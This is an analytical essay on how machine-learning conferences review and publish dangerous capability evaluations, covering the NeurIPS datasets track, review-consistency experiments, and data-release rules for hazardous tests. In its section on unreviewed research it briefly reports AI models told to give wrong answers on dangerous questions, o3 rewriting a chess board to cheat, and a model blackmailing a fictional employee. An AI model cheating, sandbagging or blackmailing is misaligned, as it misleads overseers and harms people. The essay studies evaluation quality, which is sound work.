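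*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined how 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers justified their work. Half were from 2008 and 2009, and half from a decade later. Performance came up in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. Because all 100 papers had succeeded, the study doesn't show how reviewers treated papers with other justifications. It does show that successful papers looked very different from a dangerous capability evaluation, which doesn't improve any model's performance and is entirely about potential harm.

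### A track with its own rules

Vanschoren and Yeung's remedy was a separate track with its own reviewers and criteria. Authors no longer had to be anonymous, but they had to document how they had collected their data and would maintain it. The track was also open to audits of existing datasets and to studies of existing systems on new data.

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174, about twelve times the fourteen or so previously accepted each year. The true increase was somewhat smaller because the track's scope was broader than that of the earlier count, with about 15% of the accepted papers covering meta-analyses, ethics and explainability. Still, people can't produce hundreds of datasets in the few months between an announcement and a deadline, so much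 of this work must already have existed or been under way. This suggests that the lack of a suitable venue was a large part of the problem.

NeurIPS (2022) reported 447 submissions in the track's second year, fewer than in its first. (NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 figure as 487, but the published acceptance rate is consistent only with 447.) Submissions more than doubled in 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024, before levelling off at 1,995 in 2025. The table compares the track with the main conference. The 2024 figure for accepted papers comes from the list that the conference posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

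| Year | Submitted to the track | Accepted | Track acceptance rate | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 25.6% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 25.7% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |

Between 2021 and 2024, submissions to the track grew 3.8-fold, while those to the main conference grew 1.7-fold. By 2024, the track accounted for about a tenth of the papers accepted across both. Researchers evidently respond to a venue that will take their work, as one would expect from the economics of academic credit.

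In the first three years of NeurIPS's Datasets and Benchmarks track, evaluation papers were accepted at a higher rate than ordinary papers, by up to eleven percentage points. The organisers deliberately removed this advantage in 2024. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) describes the matching rates as a first step towards holding both kinds of paper to the same standard. At the 2023 rate, the track would have accepted about 594 papers in 2024, or 134 more than it did. Equal acceptance rates are weak evidence that reviewers value the two kinds of work equally, because organisers can set the rates regardless of what reviewers think of the papers.

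The track's chairs report that reviewers' scores tend to be high and close together, partly because a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way that a proof or an algorithm can be. Scores alone therefore can't settle many decisions. In 2025 the chairs asked senior area chairs, who oversee groups of area chairs, to rank their papers and to make a written case for any ranked paper that scored below the track's average. The chairs wanted papers that were important as well as correct, and admitted that they still had to explain to reviewers what that meant.

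Under this system, a biosecurity test's success may depend on the senior area chair. The chairs recognised that a dataset for a small research area might be worth as much as one for a popular problem. A senior area chair who worries about engineered viruses can therefore argue for such a test, but one who doesn't may see it as a narrow set of questions about laboratory technique.

### What authors complained about

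After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed the track's authors and got 851 replies. When asked about new rules on hosting and documenting data, 58% of authors agreed the rules had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% said the quality of reviewing needed to improve. Some of this last group complained that reviewers emphasised "methodological novelty over real-world impact".

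The survey is weak evidence that conferences undervalue evaluation, though the complaint about novelty will be familiar to people who believe they do. Only some of the roughly 213 authors in this group (a quarter of 851) mentioned novelty, and NeurIPS doesn't report how many. Others complained about reviewers who ignored authors' replies or relied on AI-generated feedback, problems that authors in any track might have. The survey also didn't ask the main track's authors the same question, and they might well have complained about novelty too.

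The complaint is most plausible for work that crosses fields. NeurIPS acknowledged that the track's reviewers didn't cover enough specialised subjects. A machine-learning researcher reviewing a test of virology skill can tell whether the scoring method is new, but may struggle to judge whether the test fills an important gap in biosecurity. They may give more weight to the method's novelty because it is easier to assess.

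### Evaluation as a subject of research

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets". NeurIPS (2026) explained that it now treats evaluation as a scientific subject in its own right, which includes user studies, audits and red-teaming as well as benchmarks. This definition covers all four kinds of dangerous capability test. The track welcomes negative results and doesn't require authors to introduce a new model or beat an earlier result. Even the main track has moved a little in this direction, since NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* encourages in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods.

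The instructions that NeurIPS gives reviewers matter more than the name. Reviewers still score originality, but NeurIPS tells them that it "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that exposing a failure or evaluating an existing method is "equally valuable". A reviewer who objects that a paper lacks novelty has to cite the earlier work. Authors choose one of eight contribution types, each with its own notes on what counts as original. Four tasks that a maker of dangerous capability evaluations might do fit these types roughly as follows.

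| Work | Closest contribution type | What would count as original |
|---|---|---|
| Building a harder successor to an old test | Benchmark design and analysis | New tasks or a new evaluation set-up |
| Checking another team's answer key | Reproducibility, auditing and stress-testing | A failure or limit that the check exposes |
| Running a laboratory trial with novices | Human-centred evaluation | A new method, or new insight into human judgement |
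| Running an old test on a new model | Empirical analysis | An insight that goes beyond the score |

The first row would cover the harder successor that VCT needs. NeurIPS now lists benchmark redesign and studies of saturation (when models score too high for a test to separate them) among the contributions it wants. These rules make a successor much easier to justify.

Laboratory trials also have a clearer place than before. Hong and colleagues' trial, which found no clear benefit from AI, would count as a largely negative result. Reviewers are supposed to ask whether audits with negative results are "deep and carefully controlled", a standard that a large randomised trial is well placed to meet. Papers on studies with human participants must also document ethical approval and fair pay.

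Results from running an old test on a new model are still hard to publish. If the score rises as expected, the result may matter a great deal to the people deciding on safeguards, but reviewers will find little insight in it. A surprising result would be easier to publish. For example, when Anthropic updated its software for running VCT, two models swapped places in the ranking. The change revealed something about the test as well as the models, and an academic could have written a paper about it.

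Some of the track's rules have become stricter. Its founders saw the anonymity requirement as an obstacle and removed it, but NeurIPS made anonymity the default again in 2026. Authors can opt out only if their work centres on a dataset that they can't anonymise, and benchmark papers must always be anonymous. This is awkward for anyone who tested a model before its release, because few organisations get such access and a reviewer could easily guess which one wrote the paper. Authors must also make their data public if the paper is accepted, which rules out some dangerous capability evaluations whatever reviewers think of them.

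The conference's slow schedule is another problem. Papers were due on 6 May 2026, decisions came on 24 September, and the conference took place in December. Even the newest models tested in a paper were at least seven months old by the time it was presented. The delay hardly matters for a benchmark that other people will keep using, but it removes much of the value of a one-off result about a particular model.

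It is uncertain whether reviewers follow the new guidance, since many of them learned to judge papers under the old criteria and "originality" is still on the review form. NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission or acceptance figures for the renamed track, so it is too early to tell whether audits and negative results are now more likely to be accepted.

### Which dangerous capability tests have got in

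Top conferences have accepted several dangerous capability tests, including some that AI companies later used. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICML, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. That year, the NeurIPS track accepted *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), a set of 200 problems from student hacking competitions. ICLR accepted *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2025), which has 40 harder competition problems, and ICML accepted *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents try to exploit 40 severe flaws in real web applications.

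ICML also accepted *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit METR. *RE-Bench* compares AI agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks. Developers treat the ability to do AI research as potentially dangerous because models that have it might speed up progress faster than people can oversee it. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, more than 500 hours of work, so a labor-intensive human baseline doesn't prevent a paper from being accepted.

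All five tests have been mostly or fully released, software can score them, and any group with access to a model can run them. Those on hazardous subjects use a safer stand-in. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge close to what an attacker would need and omits the most sensitive questions. Three of the five tests are about hacking, which has a ready supply of public problems from old competitions and disclosed flaws, while virology has no such supply.

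None of the five is a laboratory trial or a test that keeps most of its questions private. The list contains only accepted papers, so it can't give an acceptance rate for dangerous capability tests or show that reviewers dislike the missing kinds. Researchers may never have submitted those. Either way, an academic who wants to publish a dangerous capability evaluation can see that the successful format has been a public, automatically scored benchmark, probably about hacking. If conferences distort this field, they are more likely to affect which kinds of tests academics build than whether they build any.

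WMDP also introduced a technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, so reviewers who wanted a new method had one. The other four papers are primarily evaluations, and they were still accepted. The sample is small, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that top conferences still reject evaluation papers on principle.

### ICML, ICLR and security conferences

ICML and ICLR both accept evaluation papers in their ordinary programmes. ICLR has a subject area for datasets and benchmarks, which makes them easier to count. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, analysed the year's accepted papers for Nebius, a cloud computing company. Excluding benchmark papers reduced their ICLR total from 5,355 to 4,915, so benchmark papers made up about 8% of ICLR's programme. That is not far below the tenth of NeurIPS's programme that came from its separate track in 2024. A conference can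 apparently accept a lot of evaluation work without such a track, at least now that NeurIPS has spent five years making the work respectable.

The same subtraction for ICML leaves only 11 papers out of 6,352. But ICML does publish benchmarks, including WMDP, CVE-Bench and RE-Bench. The count is most likely low because ICML files them under other subjects, though Sokolov and Kogan don't explain how they identified benchmark papers. Vanschoren's slides mention talks with ICML about adopting the NeurIPS approach.

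Security conferences judge contributions differently from machine-learning conferences. Security researchers have always published attacks, and a paper that shows how to break into a widely used system doesn't have to improve an algorithm, so an evaluation showing that an AI agent can carry out a real attack fits in more naturally. Since 2010, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the leading security conferences, has also invited papers that organise and reassess existing knowledge without new results. At USENIX Security, another leading conference, volunteers test the software and data behind accepted papers and award badges if they work. This gives authors some credit for careful engineering that readers might never notice.

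But security reviewers like new tools too. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at USENIX Security, began with a benchmark of 13 practice targets and found that language models handled individual steps of a break-in but lost track of the overall plan. It then presented a system built to correct this weakness, and took its title from that system. The benchmark alone would have made a less typical security paper. Security venues are also of little help for biological tests, because their reviewers have no more reason to know virology than those at NeurIPS.

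### Prestige and jobs

Prestige is harder to measure than acceptance, but the formal signs of lower status have mostly disappeared. The track's papers appeared in separate, associated proceedings in 2021 but now appear in the same proceedings as other NeurIPS papers (NeurIPS, 2026).

NeurIPS (2026) announced nine paper awards, and three went to the Evaluations and Datasets track, one as a best paper and two as runners-up. That is a generous share for a track that supplied about a tenth of accepted papers in 2024. However, each track chose its own winners, so its papers weren't competing with the main track's. The awards show that the organisers want to honour this work, but not how an evaluation paper would have done if a single committee had compared it with new algorithms.

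Hiring committees do make that kind of comparison, but there is little direct evidence of how they treat evaluation papers. Their treatment may depend on how closely they read. A committee that counts papers will probably give a paper in the track the same credit as any other NeurIPS paper. A more careful committee will notice the track, and some members may still think that building a test is less impressive than inventing a method. Vanschoren worried about this from the start and insisted on an equally high standard so that the track's papers would not be second-class.

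Shared authorship may harm evaluation researchers' careers more than prejudice against their work does. Sokolov and Kogan found that 21% of the NeurIPS papers on AI agents in 2026 had ten or more authors, compared with 7% of all papers. The WMDP paper has more than fifty. The first few authors benefit from such a paper, but a young biologist listed thirtieth has little to show a hiring committee, and fair reviewing can't fix that.

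### Re-testing and upkeep

Conferences have been much slower to reward people who maintain existing tests. In 2025, 84% of the papers accepted to the NeurIPS track introduced new datasets, which left at most 16% for everything else, from software tools to audits of earlier work. The reproducibility track at the 2026 conference accepted just 16 papers, according to *MLRC 2026* (ML Reproducibility Challenge, 2026).

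Researchers also get most of the credit for a benchmark when its paper is accepted, which is early in the benchmark's useful life. Vanschoren reports that quite a few of the track's datasets and benchmarks are no longer accessible, often because their authors paid too little attention to hosting and maintenance. Since 2025, NeurIPS has required authors to put their data on an established platform or host it properly themselves. This should keep the files online, but it won't get anyone to correct wrong answers, replace leaked questions or repair the scoring software when a new model breaks it.

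Fast progress in AI eases the problem somewhat by giving researchers more chances to publish new tests. Vanschoren observes that many AI communities have converged on fewer and fewer datasets, but that language-model benchmarks may be an exception because models outgrow them so quickly. Academic credit can therefore encourage researchers to build harder tests for dangerous capabilities as models improve, provided that the tests can be public.

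Comparing models over several years requires somebody to keep running the same test in the same way. SecureBio does this with its public dashboard, but neither the old nor the new NeurIPS criteria give much credit for it. The 2026 guidance makes it easier to publish an audit, but mainly one that finds something wrong. If an academic spent months checking VCT's answer key and found it sound, developers would have a better reason to trust their thresholds, but the academic would still have to persuade reviewers that the result was a new insight.

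## Can peer review tell a good evaluation from a poor one?

Top machine-learning conferences now accept many evaluation papers, and people who rely on evaluations to choose safeguards might reasonably take acceptance as a sign that a test is sound. Acceptance is a reliable sign only if reviewers notice the important flaws and a different set of reviewers would have made roughly the same decision.

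### Flaws in accepted benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of construct validity in language-model benchmarks that had passed peer review. The search began with 46,114 articles from three leading machine-learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three leading language-processing conferences (2020 to 2024). A keyword search left 2,189 articles, and a small language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 specialists then picked out the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a specialist answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

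| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 16% figure is the most worrying, because a reviewer can notice missing error bars without knowing anything about the subject. Without them, readers can't tell whether a three-point lead on a test could be due to chance. Definitions were more common, but almost half of them concerned contested concepts, such as "harmlessness".

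These results call for some caution. A benchmark can work well even if its authors never explain why. The coding also involved judgement. When two specialists coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most importantly, Bean and colleagues didn't examine rejected papers, which may have been much worse, so their review shows that many weak practices get past reviewers but not how often reviewers catch them.

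An earlier audit, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), found similar problems when it scored 24 benchmarks, most of them in common use, against 46 criteria. For 14 of the 24, the developers had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, and for 17 they provided no easy way to reproduce the results. The lowest score, 5.5 out of 15, went to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. ICLR had accepted MMLU in 2021, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used it to present their models. One of the 46 criteria was acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue, so MMLU presumably came last despite earning points for passing review.

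Most of these criteria concern documentation, code and upkeep. Reuel and colleagues did not assess whether each benchmark measures what it is supposed to, because that would take specialists in every field covered. Conference reviewers face the same difficulty when judging a biosecurity test.

### How a benchmark can pass review and mismeasure danger

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from language models. It appeared in 2022 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference. A reviewer could check that the questions were clear, that the official answers were right and that the models of the time often got them wrong. Other researchers then used it to study truthfulness and even deception, treating a higher score as a sign of a more honest model.

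In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether this was true of TruthfulQA and many other safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it to measure each model's general capability. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on TruthfulQA matched their ranking on capability.

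TruthfulQA was largely another test of general ability. The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general ability was 81.2%, where 100% would mean identical rankings. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

This is a problem because a capable model can have accurate information and still deceive people. A developer could train a larger model that scores higher on TruthfulQA and announce progress on safety, even though the model was no more honest and had become better able to mislead. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The reviewers who accepted TruthfulQA could hardly have foreseen this problem, since most of the models in the analysis did not exist yet.

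Some safety benchmarks, including several tests of bias, did measure something distinct, but it was hard to predict which ones would. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) develops the statistics further. Several tests of one ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Checking this takes several tests and many models, so researchers who create a new kind of test often can't do it before they submit.

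A dangerous capability evaluation can correlate strongly with general ability and still be valid, since more capable models may well be more dangerous. It is invalid if its score doesn't predict whether the model could help someone cause harm. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the purpose of evaluating AI is prediction, and that evaluators should put predictive validity first. VCT, the virology question set, shows how hard it is to judge predictive validity from a paper. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which took 153 participants and eight weeks, found that models that had outscored virologists on VCT gave novices no clear benefit. Even such a trial uses a harmless stand-in for an attack, the outcome a biosecurity test is ultimately supposed to predict, and everyone hopes never to have data on real attacks.

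### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling reviewers which papers were duplicates. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment.

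| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Committees reject most papers, so they agree on many rejections even by chance, and a disagreement rate of 23% makes them look more consistent about acceptances than they are. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Acceptance is therefore evidence that other reviewers would like a paper, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again.

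Being more selective would not have helped. In 2021, the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists. A prize or spotlight talk is therefore a poor guide to which evaluations deserve the most trust.

Reviewers also disagreed about which papers raised ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The numbers are small and the flags covered all kinds of ethical problem, but the results give little reason to expect that ordinary reviewers will reliably spot a dangerous capability evaluation that reveals too much.

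To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all the paper's reviewers perceived, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared part and the personal part accounted for almost exactly equal amounts of the variation in scores.

They also counted the citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, those with lower scores received fewer citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, especially for benchmarks, as MMLU's popularity shows. But the conclusion is plausible for evaluations too,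 because a hopeless test is easier to recognise than an excellent one.

Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If machine-learning reviewers share a preference for new methods, they may consistently undervalue a careful re-test.

Both experiments covered ordinary NeurIPS submissions, most of which were not evaluations, and the more recent one is five years old. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to estimate that two committees reviewing the same ICLR papers would disagree on 20–25% of them, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025, although annual submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat underestimated disagreement.

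### How closely reviewers look, and whether experts agree

Some reviewers judge dataset papers without directly inspecting the data. When NeurIPS surveyed the reviewers of its 2025 datasets and benchmarks track, 11% of those who replied reported doing this. Only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers replied, so the 11% is about 17 people. The true share could be higher, since reviewers who don't inspect the data may also be less likely to answer a survey.

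Checking a dataset also takes far more work than opening it. For VCT, other virologists went through every question before the answers were trusted. A volunteer with several papers to review can look at a sample and may catch a badly worded question, but is unlikely to find ten wrong answers among several hundred.

Reviewers with more time and expertise might still disagree about which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair.

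Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all judgements, so talking didn't help in general. It rose to 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. To build a benchmark with clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which one proposal beat the other by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement on these easier comparisons was 77%.

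Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. An editor can't remove that kind of disagreement by finding better-qualified reviewers.

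*TASTE* probably makes experts look less consistent than they would be when reviewing a finished evaluation. Before the discussions began, they had 90 minutes for about fifteen proposals, or about six minutes each. Some proposals were outside their speciality, and none had results to examine. The study is better evidence about choosing which evaluations to build than about judging them once they exist.

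### Papers and reviews written by AI

AI has made reviewing harder because papers now take less effort to write. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records and identifies trustworthy evaluation as the main bottleneck. Many reviewers also use AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports that a detection tool classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. ICML rejected 497 papers that year after catching reviewers who had agreed not to use language models and then used them.

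Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers without human oversight. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher, although the science was the same. The study used models such as GPT-5.1, and newer models may be harder to fool. AI reviews also did well in a trial at another conference, AAAI, where participants preferred them to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors.

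An AI reviewer could also do work that volunteers rarely have time for, such as rerunning the scoring software and checking every answer. But dangerous capability evaluations are harder to review this way, because many models refuse to discuss hazardous questions, and a reviewer who pastes a private test into a chatbot may leak it to the company whose models the test is meant to evaluate.

### What happens without review

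Many well-known claims about dangerous AI never went through peer review, and some rested on weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, made this criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) could not find formal peer review for any of the primary studies they cited as evidence of scheming. They compared the field to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, and complained of anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and exaggerated conclusions.

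In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They warned governments that models might hide their abilities, but the result could equally mean that models follow instructions. OpenAI later gave Astra a similar instruction, but mainly to learn whether a monitor would notice, which this design can test. Another study reported that models cheated at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. The claim did hold for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

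A competent reviewer could have raised these objections from the text alone, which is the best argument for sending such work to review. But machine-learning reviewers may not have insisted on them, given how many benchmarks they accept without any statistical test. The history of ape research also supports peer review less than the comparison suggests. *Science* published early results on Washoe, the first of the famous signing chimpanzees, in 1969. Enthusiasm for the research collapsed only after the psychologist Herbert Terrace rewatched videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that the trainers had been prompting the signs.

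Openness can expose some of the flaws that peer review is meant to catch. Summerfield and colleagues praised researchers who study scheming in AI models for releasing their data and code, and based some of their criticisms on what those researchers had disclosed. In one experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, and the researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal.

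*AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, a Substack reply by harrymayne1, accepts the recommendations but argues that the institute did not explain why quality matters. A single convincing example is enough to show that a threat is worth worrying about. But deciding how much money and talent to devote to it requires knowing how often the behaviour occurs and how hard it is to provoke. A misleading evaluation draws resources away from other threats. Some researchers defend "scary demos" because they attract funding to the whole field. harrymayne1 suspects that the demos bring in more funding than they misdirect, but warns that exaggeration could damage the field's credibility and make progress harder to measure.

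The same distinction is useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities. One verified success is enough to show that an AI agent can break into a fully updated browser, but evidence that chatbots make novices more dangerous has to include a comparison with novices who don't have chatbots.

Early claims about bioweapons often lacked a comparison between people with and without a language model. In 2023 Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named potential pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. Critics objected that without a control group, nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine. Early in 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND each published a study that included such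 a comparison, and neither found a statistically significant difference. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed OpenAI's result, arguing that the company had used too strict a statistical correction and so had played down a real effect.

Better reviewing would have improved this debate by making both sides say what their evidence could support, but it would not have settled how dangerous the next models would be. Given what Anthropic now concludes about its strongest model, the early warnings may have been both poorly supported and broadly right.

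### What a reviewer is in a position to see

Whether reviewers catch a flaw depends largely on where the evidence for it is.

| Flaw | Where the evidence is | Can a conference reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison group | In the paper | Yes |
| No estimate of uncertainty | In the paper | Yes, but many let it pass |
| Wrong answers in the key | In the questions | Only with specialist knowledge and time |
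| A clue that gives away the answer | In transcripts of the model at work | Rarely |
| Scores that only reflect general ability | In results from many models | Usually not until after publication |
| Scores that don't predict real harm | In a separate trial | No |

Acceptance after peer review is moderate evidence that a paper's reasoning has no glaring fault, but much weaker evidence that its test measures danger. A developer who wants to base a safeguard on a published test can learn more from later checks, such as whether independent specialists agree with the test's answers and whether its scores match what people manage to do in a trial.

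If the test is secret, even an expert reviewer can't look for wrong answers or giveaway clues.

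## What happens to an evaluation that cannot be fully published?

NeurIPS mostly declines to publish secret tests. Anyone who submits a new dataset to its evaluation track must show it to reviewers and release it to the public if the paper is accepted. The narrow exceptions suit medical records and harmless benchmarks better than questions about dangerous viruses.

### What the 2026 rules require

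NeurIPS requires authors to submit a new dataset in its final form with the paper. Reviewers and area chairs must be able to open it without asking the authors for access, or NeurIPS may reject the paper without review. The data doesn't have to be public at this stage. Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle, two of the recommended hosting sites, let authors share a private link.

Once a paper is accepted, its authors must make the dataset public by the deadline for the camera-ready version, the final text for the proceedings. NeurIPS warns that it may otherwise remove the paper. NeurIPS (2025) set that year's deadline five weeks after the decisions. Showing reviewers a whole test and later publishing only the harmless part would also be risky, because the conference can remove a paper if its dataset changes in a way that invalidates the reviews.

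NeurIPS lets authors keep a private hold-out set to guard against contamination. They have to describe it in the paper, but the paper's main contribution must be the part they release. NeurIPS sets no minimum size for that part, so reviewers have to decide whether it justifies a paper on its own.

NeurIPS allows credentialed access only as "an exceptional measure". Screening applicants must be necessary for the public good, as it might be for sensitive medical data. The screening must follow an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, gives quick access and is guaranteed to last for many years. The conference's model is PhysioNet, an archive of medical data that admits anyone who learns how to handle data about human subjects and agrees to the rules. Authors who use credentialed access to restrict data for other reasons risk rejection without review.

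The rules for code are more flexible than those for new datasets, which authors can't withhold even if they explain why. Authors must release their code if their main contribution is reusable software, such as a benchmark suite or a test environment. For analytical or empirical papers, they can withhold code if they explain why, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge whether the paper contains enough detail without it.

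The hosting rules don't apply to work that introduces no new data, and the mandatory checks for user studies and red-teaming don't include data release. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' therefore has fewer openness requirements to meet than a question set, although the paper must still describe the design in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

NeurIPS requires the form that accompanies each new dataset to cover the risks of misuse and to include evidence that the data measures what it is supposed to (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers can also refer a paper to ethics specialists if they think its data is too easy to get. The reviewing guidelines give the example of a child-safety dataset without proper access controls. But the conference's code of ethics offers little guidance on hazardous test questions. It recommends controlled release for models with a high risk of misuse, while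 its advice on sensitive data is about privacy.

### How the rules became stricter

The track originally allowed more secrecy than it does now. When Vanschoren and Yeung announced it in 2021, they welcomed papers on advanced ways of collecting data "even if the data itself cannot be shared". NeurIPS (2021) exempted such papers from the usual data documents. Authors could choose where to host new datasets and, with a strong reason, could delay release for up to a year after the submission deadline. The conditions for credentialed access have barely changed since then.

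In 2025 the organisers still welcomed work on data that authors couldn't share, but they added that private datasets "cannot be listed as contributions". Authors also had to validate their methods on public data. The 2026 call still includes advanced data collection but no longer mentions data that can't be shared, so teams with secret data no longer have an explicit invitation to submit. The organisers may only have wanted a shorter list.

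Losing the one-year delay matters most for cybersecurity. Details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once the maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. This can take longer than five weeks, but a year would often be enough. Delay is much less useful in virology, because no equivalent fix makes advice on rescuing a failed experiment safe to publish.

### The case for openness

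Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, defended the hosting rules on practical grounds. Public repositories keep datasets available for longer, standard formats make results easier to reproduce, and reviewers can rely on automatic checks. Dead links had been a problem, and the new rules didn't eliminate them. In NeurIPS's survey of its 2025 reviewers, about 10% of respondents reported trouble getting the data, most often because of missing or broken links or very large files.

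Openness is also fairer to outsiders. If authors decide who can have their data, they can help friends and refuse critics, and a doctoral student at an unknown university may never get an answer. The ban on personal requests takes this power away from authors, but it also rules out the simplest way to protect a hazardous test, which is to ask who wants it and why.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies' private tests might reveal a danger, but that outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards. Li and colleagues wanted to remove hazardous knowledge from models, and other groups could compare methods for doing this only with a shared test. This is a good reason to make some tests of dangerous knowledge public, though it doesn't require every test to be public.

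The track seems to have accepted few papers with secret datasets under the 2025 rules. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found that 72 of the 497 papers accepted that year, or about 14%, listed no public address for a dataset. But around 16% of accepted papers introduced no new dataset, which could explain nearly all of the missing addresses.

### One virology test, four routes to publication

Suppose a university team writes 300 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Biosecurity advisers clear 100 of them for publication and judge the other 200 too hazardous. The team wants a paper at NeurIPS.

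Full release would bring the most credit, since anyone could run the test and cite it. It would also give potential attackers 200 hazardous questions with expert-checked answers, and expose the test to contamination. Taking the files down later wouldn't reverse this, because copies would survive. A responsible team would rule out full release, however much it might help their careers.

If the team releases only the 100 harmless questions, it can describe the other 200 as a private hold-out set. The paper then has to succeed on the strength of a third of the work. Its results are also less precise. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

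1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

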